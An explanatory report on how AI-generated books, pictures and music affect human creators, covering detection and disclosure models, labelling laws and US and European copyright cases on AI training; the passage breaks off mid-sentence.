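Suppose a reader values human-written books at 10 and AI-written ones at 4, but can't tell them apart before buying. If half the books on sale are AI-written, a book is worth 7 on average, and the reader will pay no more than that. An author who needs 8 to cover the cost of writing loses money and quits. That leaves only AI-written books, for which the reader will pay at most 4. The reader and the author would both have gained from a sale at 9, but that sale no longer happens. The economist George Akerlof described this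 problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, where buyers can't tell which cars are faulty.

With these numbers, human authors stay in business only while AI books make up less than a third of the books on sale. A detector that labels AI books can raise this limit. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly labels 5 per cent of human books. With 100 books of each kind, 95 human and 10 AI books go unlabelled, and are worth about 9.4 each. The other 5 human and 90 AI books are labelled, and are worth about 4.3 each. A human author, whose book could fall in either group, earns about 9.2 on average and stays in business.

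| AI share of books on sale | AI books the detector catches | Value of an unlabelled book | Average income of a human author | Does the author stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No detector | 7.0 | 7.0 | No |
| 50% | 90% | 9.4 | 9.2 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 7.9 | 7.8 | No |
| 90% | 90% | 7.1 | 6.9 | No |

When half the books are AI-written, the detector has to catch about 59 per cent of the AI-written ones to keep the author in business. Evasion could easily push the catch rate below that. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a commercial detector flagged only 3 per cent of the passages from fine-tuned models. A large increase in AI books has a similar effect even if the detector stays accurate, because the number it misses grows with the number of AI books. At a 90 per cent catch rate, the author has to quit once AI books exceed about 80 per cent of the market.

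Labels don't help human authors if readers don't care whether a person or an AI wrote a book. Readers who value both kinds of book at 7 will pay 7 regardless of the label.

Even readers who do care may not pay enough. Once AI books are labeled, their sellers can compete only on price, which may fall close to zero. A reader who wants just one book then gains 4 from an AI book, and will choose a human book only if it costs 6 or less. The author needs 8, so she quits even though every label is correct. Labels can stop AI works from passing as human, but they can't protect human creators from a cheap substitute that buyers choose knowingly, which is how the illustrator in the earlier example lost every customer.

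### Who admits to using AI?

Many platforms also ask creators to disclose their use of AI, and punish those they catch hiding it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) analyzes how creators would respond to such a mandate and when it is better for the platform than using a detector alone.

In their model, a human-made work brings in revenue of 1 and costs c to make. An AI-made work has quality v and costs a fraction δ of c. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue, and its detector catches AI works with probability β. When viewers see an AI label, they value the work at a fraction f of its quality. This fraction ranges from 0 for creators whose audience rejects AI completely to 1 for those whose audience doesn't mind it. If the platform catches someone hiding AI use, viewers mark the work down by a further factor k, and the creator faces a penalty p.

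Under a mandate, a creator chooses whichever of these pays most:

- no AI: (1 − r) − c
- AI with disclosure: (1 − r)fv − δc
- hidden AI: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

Creators whose audiences most dislike AI therefore avoid it, and those whose audiences mind it least use it openly. Hiding AI use appeals to creators in between, because a label would hurt them a lot, but not enough to make them give up the savings from AI.

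Wu and colleagues set β at 0.6, k at 0.8, r at 0.3 and c at 0.5 in their illustrations. If AI also halves the cost and matches human quality (δ = 0.5 and v = 1), about 40 per cent of creators work without AI when there is only a detector. Under a disclosure mandate, 64 per cent do, the rest disclose their AI use, and a penalty of 0.11 is enough to stop anyone from hiding it. About 36 per cent of works carry a label in both cases. But under the mandate, the labelled works all come from creators whose audiences mind AI least, so the labels reduce revenue by less and the platform earns about 5 per cent more.

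The mandate reduces revenue if AI is much better than people. When v is 1.5, the best penalty for the platform is about 0.31. At that penalty, 32 per cent of creators avoid AI, 21 per cent hide it and 47 per cent disclose it. Revenue is about 2 per cent lower than with a detector alone, because the mandate discourages people from making the better product. Wu and colleagues conclude that a mandate benefits the platform only when both the quality and the cost savings of AI are moderate. For very good AI, the platform's best penalty is zero.

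They also prove that a mandate always lowers creators' total profit, by about 11 per cent in the example with equal quality. But the loss falls entirely on creators who use AI or would have used it. Those who avoid AI earn 0.2 with or without the mandate. The model cannot show a gain for them, because its creators don't compete with each other and its viewers never suspect that an unlabelled work is AI-made. It therefore leaves out the problem that makes human authors quit in the book example.

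### Can people tell without a label?

In late 2024, a popular blog showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked which were by humans. More than 11,000 people took part. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a median score of 60 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

AI-written text is no easier for most people to recognise. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites experiments in which people recognised AI-written self-descriptions 50 to 52 per cent of the time, and others in which training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. People who use AI to write every day do much better, at least with non-fiction. Most of these tests used older models, so the average reader probably does no better now.

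People were also more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. Chen and colleagues asked everyone in the picture test to name one. People believed their own favourite was human-made 77 per cent of the time, while others believed this of the same pictures only 55 per cent of the time. The gap was just as large for AI-made favourites. The hidden-quality argument depends on buyers distrusting all unlabelled works equally, but these viewers were less suspicious of the works they liked best. A very good AI picture can therefore earn the extra appreciation people reserve for human art, while a human artist whose picture doesn't appeal to them may be suspected of using AI.

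Even among respondents with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60 per cent among those with the most positive opinion. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite and thought a human had made it.

### What labels do to enjoyment and sales

In experiments that show people identical works under different labels, people consistently judge a work more harshly when it carries an AI label. Dibia cites one in which 565 people rated paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled "AI-generated". Chen and colleagues review similar results for music and news headlines. *Know Your Author* (2026) proposes one possible reason, which is that readers who see an AI label assume little effort went into the work.

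A label can reduce people's enjoyment of a work without changing the work itself. This leaves buyers worse off if they only want a pretty picture for the wall. But the label can help those who want to support artists or feel a connection with another person, because they might have chosen a different picture if they had known that AI made this one.

Ratings are also an imperfect guide to purchases. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found only limited effects beyond perceived accuracy, and *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which labels did not significantly change how much people said they would engage with posts. Wu and colleagues cite a stronger effect on behaviour from 2019, when customers bought much less after learning that a sales agent was a chatbot, though that disclosure concerned the salesperson rather than the product. On the stock-image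 platform, where sellers had to label AI pictures, sales of human-made pictures still fell by about 30 per cent.

Labels also change how people judge unlabelled works. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after someone explains how the labelling works. Human authors benefit from this in the book example, where an unlabelled book rises in value from 7 to 9.4. But if readers overestimate the detector and treat every unlabelled book as human-written, they will pay 10 for unlabelled AI books worth 4 to them. Incomplete labelling can therefore make hiding AI use more profitable than it would be without labels.

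### Why producers keep quiet

In June 2023, a director of Marvel's television series *Secret Invasion* revealed that AI had generated the pictures in its opening credits. The disclosure drew a public outcry, and Marvel responded by saying that AI was only one of many tools used and had replaced no artists' jobs. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, by the law professor Jacob Noti-Victor, opens with this case.

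Copyright gives producers a second reason not to disclose their use of AI. American law protects only human authorship, so rivals may freely copy the AI-generated parts of a work. The US Copyright Office refused to protect the AI-generated images in one comic book and allowed only thin protection for the author's arrangement of the material. Applicants have to declare AI-generated content when they register a work, but Noti-Victor expects that most will be motivated to conceal it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork*.

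Noti-Victor argues that hiding AI use harms audiences even if they enjoy the work. People care how a work was made as well as what it is like. Some object to AI replacing workers, some value the authenticity of a human creation, and fans want to hear from a particular artist. Noti-Victor adds that art lets people see themselves in another person and learn what others are capable of, and that hiding AI use undermines this by reducing every work to entertainment.

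One objection to requiring AI labels is that publishers have never had to name their ghostwriters. Noti-Victor answers that a ghostwriter is still a human the reader can connect with. This is convincing for a memoir or a poem, but much weaker for background music in a shop, where few listeners want to connect with the composer.

Instead of labels on everything, Noti-Victor suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could pursue producers who mislead buyers in specific cases. Courts could also treat a false claim of human authorship as copyright misuse and refuse to enforce the copyright, even in the human-made parts. That would worry a film studio, whose income depends on stopping unauthorized copies, but would have little effect on someone who uploads thousands of AI songs and doesn't plan to sue anyone.

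### Light use, heavy use and false accusations

A simple label puts an author who asks a chatbot to suggest a better opening line in the same category as the man who sells 445 books written by ChatGPT. This could do the first author considerable harm. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. If admitting to small amounts of help damages trust, honest authors will either avoid useful tools or start hiding their use of them.

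Noti-Victor would require disclosure only when AI generates a central creative element of a work, a distinction that copyright law already tries to make. The European Union also distinguishes between generating and editing in its rules on hidden marks in AI output. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines exempt spellchecking, light polishing and noise removal, but not rewriting that changes a text's style or meaning.

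The guidelines also exempt AI translations of text. The Commission reasons that translation leaves the content the same, but readers of translated novels may well disagree. Under this exemption, a publisher can replace a human translator with a system whose output carries no mark, even though translators are among the people most threatened by AI.

Labelling can also harm people who did not use AI, through false accusations. In the book example, a human author whose book is wrongly labelled receives 4.3 for something that cost 8. At a 5 per cent error rate, a detector would wrongly flag at least 60,000 e-books released on Amazon each year. The best detectors now seem to make far fewer mistakes with human text. But Wu and colleagues cite tests in which detectors performed unevenly across languages, so they could wrongly flag the same people repeatedly. In their model, human creators always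 clear their names through a free appeal, which few real platforms could promise.

Readers also accuse authors of using AI without relying on detectors or labels. Dibia studied 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4 per cent suspected AI authorship, rising to 35 per cent for books about generative AI. Sometimes several reviewers of the same book gave concrete evidence, such as an author who did not exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic writing. Reliable labels could protect human authors from such suspicion, but unreliable ones would make it seem officially confirmed.

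### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places different duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the professionals who use them. Providers must put machine-readable marks in the text, images, sound and video their systems generate. A later amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

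Software can read these marks, but the public can't see them. Visible labels are compulsory only for deepfakes, meaning realistic images, sound or video that could pass as authentic, and for text that informs the public on matters of public interest without human review. The European Commission's guidelines imply the following for creative and journalistic work:

| AI-made work | Is a visible label compulsory? |
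|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | No |
| Self-published book on climate change that nobody reviewed | Yes |
| Newspaper article checked by a responsible editor | No |
| Picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | No |
| Film with a digital replica of a dead actor | Yes, in a form that doesn't spoil the film |
| Music in the style of an existing artist | Yes, in a form that doesn't spoil the music |

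People who use AI privately do not have to label its output, but those who regularly earn money from using it count as professionals, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

These rules are meant to prevent deception about facts, and they do little for a novelist competing with AI-written fiction. They might even do some harm, because readers who get used to labels on AI-written news could infer that a person wrote any novel without a label.

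A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. Signatories promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a tool for checking whether a work is AI-generated (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. The marks could eventually matter more for creative work than the visible labels do, because a bookshop or streaming service could read them and show its own notice instead of relying on a detector that only estimates whether a work is AI-generated. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks, but Article 50 does not oblige them to tell customers that a novel was written by AI.

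China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. They require both visible labels and hidden marks, and the visible labels are required on more than deepfakes and news. Platforms must check uploads for the marks. If they find signs of AI but no mark, they must tell users that the work is suspected of being AI-generated. This makes evasion harder but also leads to more false accusations.

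The United States has no general federal rule for labeling AI-made works, and a bill introduced in Congress in 2023 made little progress. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to give the public tools for detecting AI-generated material, as The Regulatory Review notes. The law covers images, video and sound, but not text, so it would not help e-book readers. New York requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, which protects actors in advertising but does not affect films or music.

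### What platforms do with the information

Deezer uses detection software to choose which tracks to label as AI-made, so uploaders can't avoid a label by not disclosing their use of AI. Few people listen to the labelled tracks, but this doesn't show that the label deters listeners, because Deezer also keeps the tracks out of its recommendations. This exclusion probably matters more to human musicians than the label does. It limits how much AI music displaces theirs, even among listeners who would ignore a label because they don't care who made a song. But a human musician whose music is wrongly flagged can lose most of their potential audience because of the exclusion.

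YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated or altered material, but says that disclosure doesn't limit a video's reach or its ability to earn money. Spotify also says it won't rank music lower because of responsible AI disclosure. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) points out that such policies leave AI works competing for the same rewards as before. They do give creators less reason to hide their use of AI, since disclosure can hurt them only through the audience's reaction. In the terms of Wu and colleagues' model, Deezer relies on detection and YouTube on creators' honesty.

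Amazon doesn't show readers what authors declare about AI, so authors can't lose sales by answering truthfully and have less reason to lie. Amazon could use their answers to catch fraud or limit mass uploads. But readers still face the hidden-quality problem. Dibia reports that in the study of 14,419 self-published novels, none of the books with substantial AI text disclosed it. Star ratings are a poor substitute for disclosure. The bestseller that drew the most suspicion in Dibia's sample averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews complained that AI had written it.

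## How do courts treat competition from AI-made works?

Labeling AI-written books does not help a novelist whose readers are happy to buy such books. Many authors, artists and publishers have therefore asked courts whether AI companies were allowed to train on their works. In the United States, the answer depends on whether the training was fair use, and largely on which losses judges count as harm.

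### The four factors

Copying a work normally requires permission from the copyright owner, and fair use is the broadest exception. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), from a think tank that favours free markets, lists the four factors that judges weigh in each case:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or "transformative"
2. the nature of the work, since factual works get less protection than creative ones
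3. how much of the work the user copied
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

A transformative use adds something new, with a different purpose or character. Google scanned millions of library books to make them searchable, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that this was fair use even though Google had copied whole books. People used the search tool to find books rather than read them. The Supreme Court was stricter in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. A commercial use with substantially the same purpose as the original can now count against the copier even if it adds new meaning.

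Novels are creative and AI developers copy them whole, which favours authors on the second and third fair use factors. But judges tolerate copying entire works if a transformative purpose requires it, so the disputes depend mostly on the first and fourth factors.

The fourth factor makes who gains and who loses a legal question, but a narrower one. In the illustrator example, the illustrator lost 100 in revenue to the AI picture, while consumer surplus rose by 60 and total surplus by 55. A judge who looked only at the market for the illustrator's work would count the lost revenue but not these gains. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a software case, the Supreme Court did tell judges to consider the public benefits of copying, but it gave no formula for weighing them against the copyright owner's loss.

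In 1994 the Supreme Court explained that a biting parody, like a bad review, can destroy demand for a song without causing the kind of harm that copyright law prevents. The owner's loss counts only if the parody takes the song's place in the market.

### Three kinds of harm

Suppose an AI company trained a chatbot on a romance writer's novels. If the chatbot reproduces whole chapters on request, some readers will no longer buy the books. Judges readily recognise this as harm, because the copies replace the original as pirated copies would. But the harm is hard to prove, because most outputs copy nothing and developers filter out many of those that would.

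The writer could also claim a lost licence fee, the money the company would have paid for permission to train on the work. This loss doesn't depend on what the chatbot produces or whether any readers switch to it.

Finally, the chatbot's users may publish thousands of new romances that don't repeat a sentence from the writer's books but attract the same readers. Lawyers call this market dilution. It may be the largest of the three losses, and the market studies of pictures and e-books mostly measure this kind of loss. It is also the most disputed, because a human rival who wrote the same romances would owe the writer nothing.

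### Anthropic's two libraries

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept both sets of files in a permanent digital library and trained its models on books selected from that library. The writers did not allege that Claude gave its users copies of their books.

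In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled separately on three ways Anthropic had used books. He found that training AI models on them was highly transformative and fair. Scanning purchased books was also fair, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed. Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair, even if Anthropic later used some of them for training, because it could have bought the books.

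Judge Alsup dismissed the argument about competition from AI-made works. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well also leads to more competing books, and copyright law does not protect authors from that. He also did not count lost licence fees as harm, because in his view the law gives authors no right to a market for licensing their work for AI training.

The ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work without proof of financial loss, though the top rate applies only to wilful infringement. At that rate, damages for the roughly 480,000 books in the case would have come to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. A court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

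The sum is a benchmark for piracy, not for training on unlicensed material, as Mills calls it. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that bought one copy of each of those books for $20 and scanned it would have spent less than $10 million and owed the authors nothing more. The payment is also unrelated to displacement, since a book brings in the same amount whether it lost half its readers to AI or none.

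### An argument endorsed in a case the authors lost

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had trained its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) points out that both judges found training on books highly transformative and, on the evidence before them, fair. But they disagreed sharply about competition.

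Judge Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor because a model lets one person produce countless competing books with very little time or effort. He therefore expected training without permission to be illegal in many cases. According to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026), this was the first time a court had set out the theory of market dilution.

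Meta won anyway, because the authors relied mainly on the other two kinds of harm. Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words from any of their books, even when an expert tried to extract them, and Chhabria refused to count lost licensing fees for training as harm. The authors presented almost no evidence of dilution, while Meta's expert found that Llama had no effect on their books' sales. The decision binds only those thirteen authors, so others can bring the same argument with better evidence.

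Chhabria expected the harm to vary. AI might take many readers from typical romances and spy novels and hardly any from a famous author, but it could keep the next famous author from getting noticed. This partly matches what happened on the stock-image platform, where most of the artists who left were weaker ones.

A writer who proved lost sales would still have to show that copying their books caused the loss. If an AI trained without those books would have produced just as many competing romances, the copying did the writer no harm. In Liang and Lu's model, removing any one work from a large archive usually changes almost nothing, so nearly every author who sued alone would fail this test, though all authors together might pass it. Sag makes the related legal objection that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative harms to a whole group.

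Authors can reply that the Supreme Court has told judges to ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. A publisher loses nothing from a single photocopied textbook page, but would lose a lot if every school copied the book. But that test concerns many people copying one work, whereas an AI company copies many works once each. Courts have not settled whether they can add up the harm across many works as they do when many people copy one work.

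### A search engine that competed with its source

The first appeals court to rule on AI training dealt with a much simpler market. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service lawyers use to search for court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered questions in plain language.

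*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross trained its legal search program. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answers were usually the passages to which Westlaw had linked those headnotes. From these examples, the program learned which passages answer which questions. It then searched about ten million decisions that anyone may copy, and showed users only text from those decisions, never the headnotes.

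On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that Ross's copying of Westlaw headnotes was not fair use, upholding a 2025 judgment that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's treatment of the four factors. Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best".

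The court rejected Ross's comparison of itself to Google's book search because Google's tool could lead readers to buy books, whereas Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. Ross advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. The second factor slightly favoured Ross because headnotes are largely factual. Ross had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but the court found this was still more than Ross needed, since it could have written its questions from the public decisions. Thomson Reuters won on the fourth factor because Ross was building a market substitute for Westlaw.

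The court found market harm even though Ross's outputs contained none of the headnotes, because it looked at what the finished product was for. This matters for generative AI because AI companies often argue that training harms nobody's market if the outputs copy nothing. The court's reasoning could threaten a company that trains a music generator on a library of background music and sells the results to the library's customers.

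But the ruling is narrow. Montgomery-Reeves notes that Ross's system was not generative and calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Thomson Reuters owned both the copied material and the service that lost customers. A novelist whose book is one of millions in a general chatbot's training data would find it much harder to show that the chatbot replaces the book. The decision also binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and most generative AI cases are in California and New York.

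Mills reads the decision as a general rule that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court described the case much more narrowly. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other courts to test soon how far the decision applies. Reactions have been predictable. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour broad access to knowledge, calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

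### Can a missing licence fee count as harm?

A lost licence fee is the easiest loss to quantify, but counting it raises an old objection that lawyers call the circularity objection. The copier owed a fee only if the use was not fair, so a court that treats the missing fee as proof of unfairness assumes its own conclusion. That reasoning would also mean that every fair use harms the market, because the owner could always have charged for it.

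In 1994, the federal appeals court in New York ruled on a case in which scientists at the oil company Texaco had been photocopying journal articles. Publishers already sold licences for this through a clearing house. The court decided to count lost licence fees, but only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". An owner cannot invent a market for the lawsuit, but a company that copies without paying when others already buy licences causes a real loss.

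In a brief filed in the case against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance argues that a licensing market for AI training now exists, and lists deals in news, pictures and music, including one between *The New York Times* and Amazon. Much of this market did not exist when the first lawsuits began in 2023, so its growth strengthens the reply to the circularity objection. The judge who first decided the Ross case had already accepted in 2025 that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough.

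These deals are ambiguous evidence. Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a court will find its training illegal, and that losing to a newspaper would cost $10 million. It should be willing to pay up to $3 million for a licence that removes the risk, even if the court would have ruled in its favour. The newspaper can then present the $3 million as proof of a market for training. If courts declare training fair, licence prices will no longer include a payment to avoid this risk.

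The remaining value comes from whatever else the deal includes, such as articles behind a paywall or a live news feed. Sag argues that licences bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit don't establish a broader market, and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. The talent agency Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation disagree. In a joint brief, they argue that training licences are workable (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

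Courts may disregard lost licensing fees even when the licensing market is well established. In 2006 the federal appeals court in New York refused to count lost fees for concert posters that a publisher had reproduced at a small size in a history of the Grateful Dead. It held that because the use was transformative, the owner had no right to the market for it. AI companies can rely on this decision if judges in New York find training transformative, and publishers can rely on the Texaco case if they don't. The argument about fees therefore depends largely on the first factor.

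### The case against OpenAI

The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases into *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The plaintiffs now include other news publishers, novelists such as George R.R. Martin, and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. If all of them qualified for the usual minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion.

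Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had broken the law against bypassing technical locks when it ignored robots.txt files. Stein has already dismissed this claim because, as Kang explains, a robots.txt file is only a request that crawlers stay away and doesn't control access.

In September 2026 the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. A judge can grant it only if no important fact is in real dispute. That condition was easy to meet in *Kadrey* because the authors had hardly any evidence of dilution. If each side now has an economist with different sales figures, Stein could accept the dilution theory and still have to leave the facts to a jury. Stein was still considering the motions in November.

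Outsiders filed 56 briefs, which Kang thinks is probably a record for copyright cases in trial courts. Of these, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 support neither. At least 44 discuss market dilution. The US government supports OpenAI. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, whose work with Sanford Grossman inspired Li's model of creators and AI users, joined a brief for the plaintiffs.

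### Is dilution just competition?

The US Copyright Office gave the theory of dilution its first official support in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on AI training. The office noted that the law refers to the "effect" on a work's market without limiting this to the effect of copies. It saw a serious risk that the speed and scale of AI output would dilute markets for works like those in the training data, by taking sales and by making human works harder to find. It also admitted that the question was new, and courts do not have to follow its opinion.

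Publishers and unions have made the argument in the OpenAI case. The Association of American Publishers fears that a flood of AI-generated books will reduce revenue and visibility. Entertainment unions quote an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that genre novelists would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the company's models improved. The prediction is evidence that OpenAI foresaw the competition, but it doesn't show how large the losses have been.

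Kang works for Authors Alliance, which calls dilution "ordinary competition" in its own brief. Copyright leaves ideas, plots and genres free for others to use. For example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says Julia Quinn has no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market if they copy nothing from her *Bridgerton* novels, even if readers choose them instead. R Street makes the same point in its subtitle, "Competition Is Not Infringement".

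A 1992 ruling by a federal appeals court in California favors AI companies. A company had copied the code of Sega's video games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The new games competed with Sega's but contained none of its protected code. The court ruled that the copying was fair and that Sega could not use copyright to keep out legitimate rivals. In the Ross case, the Third Circuit distinguished such decisions because the copying in them was necessary, whereas Ross had copied the headnotes only because it was easier. It therefore matters whether an AI company needs modern copyrighted novels to train a good model, and the answer probably differs between a chatbot that writes computer code and one sold as a tool for novelists.

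Authors Alliance also warns that a rule made for AI would apply to other uses. Suppose a teacher photocopies fifty romances to work out what makes them sell, then publishes a guide that helps a thousand people write their own. If courts count harm from competing books that copy nothing, the copyright owners of the fifty romances could cite lost sales to all thousand books as harm from the teacher's photocopying. A court could try to prevent this by counting only competition on the enormous scale of AI. But then it would have to decide how much competition is too much, and the Copyright Act sets no threshold.

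Neither position fits the economics well. If every sale lost to an AI work counts as harm, the case against AI gets stronger as its works get better for buyers. But treating all competition as harmless ignores the possibility that human creators stop working, AI works then get worse, and buyers eventually lose too, as in the illustrator example. This can happen even if no AI work copies anything. Ordinary human competition rarely causes it, because a rival novelist adds new human work to the market.

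A rule with a better economic basis would count displacement as harm when it reduces the supply of new human work enough to hurt the public. Judges could apply this rule under existing law, because the Supreme Court allows them to weigh public benefits, but they would need a lot of evidence. The evidence of a fall in human output is stronger for pictures than for e-books, so the rule would favour illustrators over many of the novelists suing OpenAI.

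News publishers have a stronger argument about retrieval than about training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, argues that training ChatGPT was probably fair but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. This distinction makes economic sense because a publisher can point to the page an answer used and, as with AI Overviews, to the visits it lost, without having to show that one article among millions shaped a model.

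### European courts ask about copies

European courts ask whether someone made a copy or communicated a work to the public, and whether a specific exception allows it, rather than weighing the four factors of American fair use. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. ChatGPT had repeated the lyrics of nine well-known German songs after simple requests. The court concluded that the model contained copies of the lyrics, and that the European exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works, did not cover them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that Stability AI's image generator was an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that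 the training happened in Britain. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a chatbot infringes a publisher's rights when it answers with text from the publisher's articles, and whether an exception covers the training. Under this approach, songwriters may win if a chatbot can recite their lyrics, even if they lost no sales, but they have no claim for commissions lost to AI songs that copy nothing.

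## Should AI companies need permission to train on creative work?

Judges deciding whether training is fair use must apply a law written long before generative AI, but legislators can write a new rule. Most proposals fall into four types.

Under a permission rule, an AI company may train only on works whose owners agree, usually for a fee. Under free use, the company may train on anything it can obtain lawfully, and creators bear any losses. Under an opt-out rule, it may train on any work whose owner has not opted out, and creators who don't opt out bear any losses. Under ex post liability, the company may also train on everything, but it must compensate creators who later prove that they lost income.

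### One hundred authors under four rules

Suppose 100 authors each plan a book that would earn them a profit of 1, and training on each book would add 3 to the value of an AI model. The model would take sales from ten of these authors, costing them 2 each. Those ten expect this, so they won't write unless something prevents the loss or makes up for it. Suppose also that finding an author and agreeing on terms costs 5, so no company will do it for a book that adds only 3.

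| Rule | Books written | Gain to the model | Compensation paid | Authors' total profit | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission first | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Free use | 90 | 270 | 0 | 90 | 360 |
| Opt-out that works | 100 | 270 | 0 | 100 | 370 |
| Ex post liability | 100 | 300 | 20 | 100 | 380 |

The AI company keeps 280 under liability, compared with 270 under free use, because paying each of the ten authors 2 secures a book worth 3 to the company. But a voluntary promise to pay wouldn't persuade these authors to write, because once their books exist, a company with a right to free use can train on them and pay nothing.

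The opt-out does almost as well if reserving a book prevents the loss. If the model can learn to write competing books from the other ninety books, the ten authors lose their sales anyway and don't write, just as under free use. The table also leaves out the effect on readers, who get ten fewer books under free use.

### Why large models are different

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) bases the economic case for liability on a distinction between small and large models.

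Suppose a company wants to build a legal assistant from a single publisher's archive. The archive adds 30 to the product's value, and the product will cost the publisher 10 in lost sales. Any fee between 10 and 30 leaves both sides better off, and with only two parties a deal is easy to reach. Copyright ensures that the publisher gets paid. In an early draft, Gans finds that copyright is better than no protection for small models like this one.

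A large model may learn from hundreds of thousands of books, and each contributes very little. Nobody knows in advance which authors will lose sales. Gans therefore assumes that negotiation is impossible and asks which rule works best without it.

Gans sets out the mathematics in the September 2024 version. Creators first choose how much to invest in the quality of their work, and an AI company chooses the quality of its model. Training on human work lowers the cost of reaching any given model quality. After the release, users can sometimes get a creator's content from the model without buying it, which Gans calls leakage. If the chance of leakage is 20 per cent, buyers will pay 20 per cent less for the original, and the creator's income also falls by 20 per cent.

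Creators know only the average leakage when they invest. Under free use they therefore all invest somewhat less, whereas in the example with 100 authors ten quit and the rest carry on. Under full copyright they invest more, but the threat of heavy damages keeps the company from using their work at all. With the specific cost functions that Gans uses, free use produces the larger total surplus if

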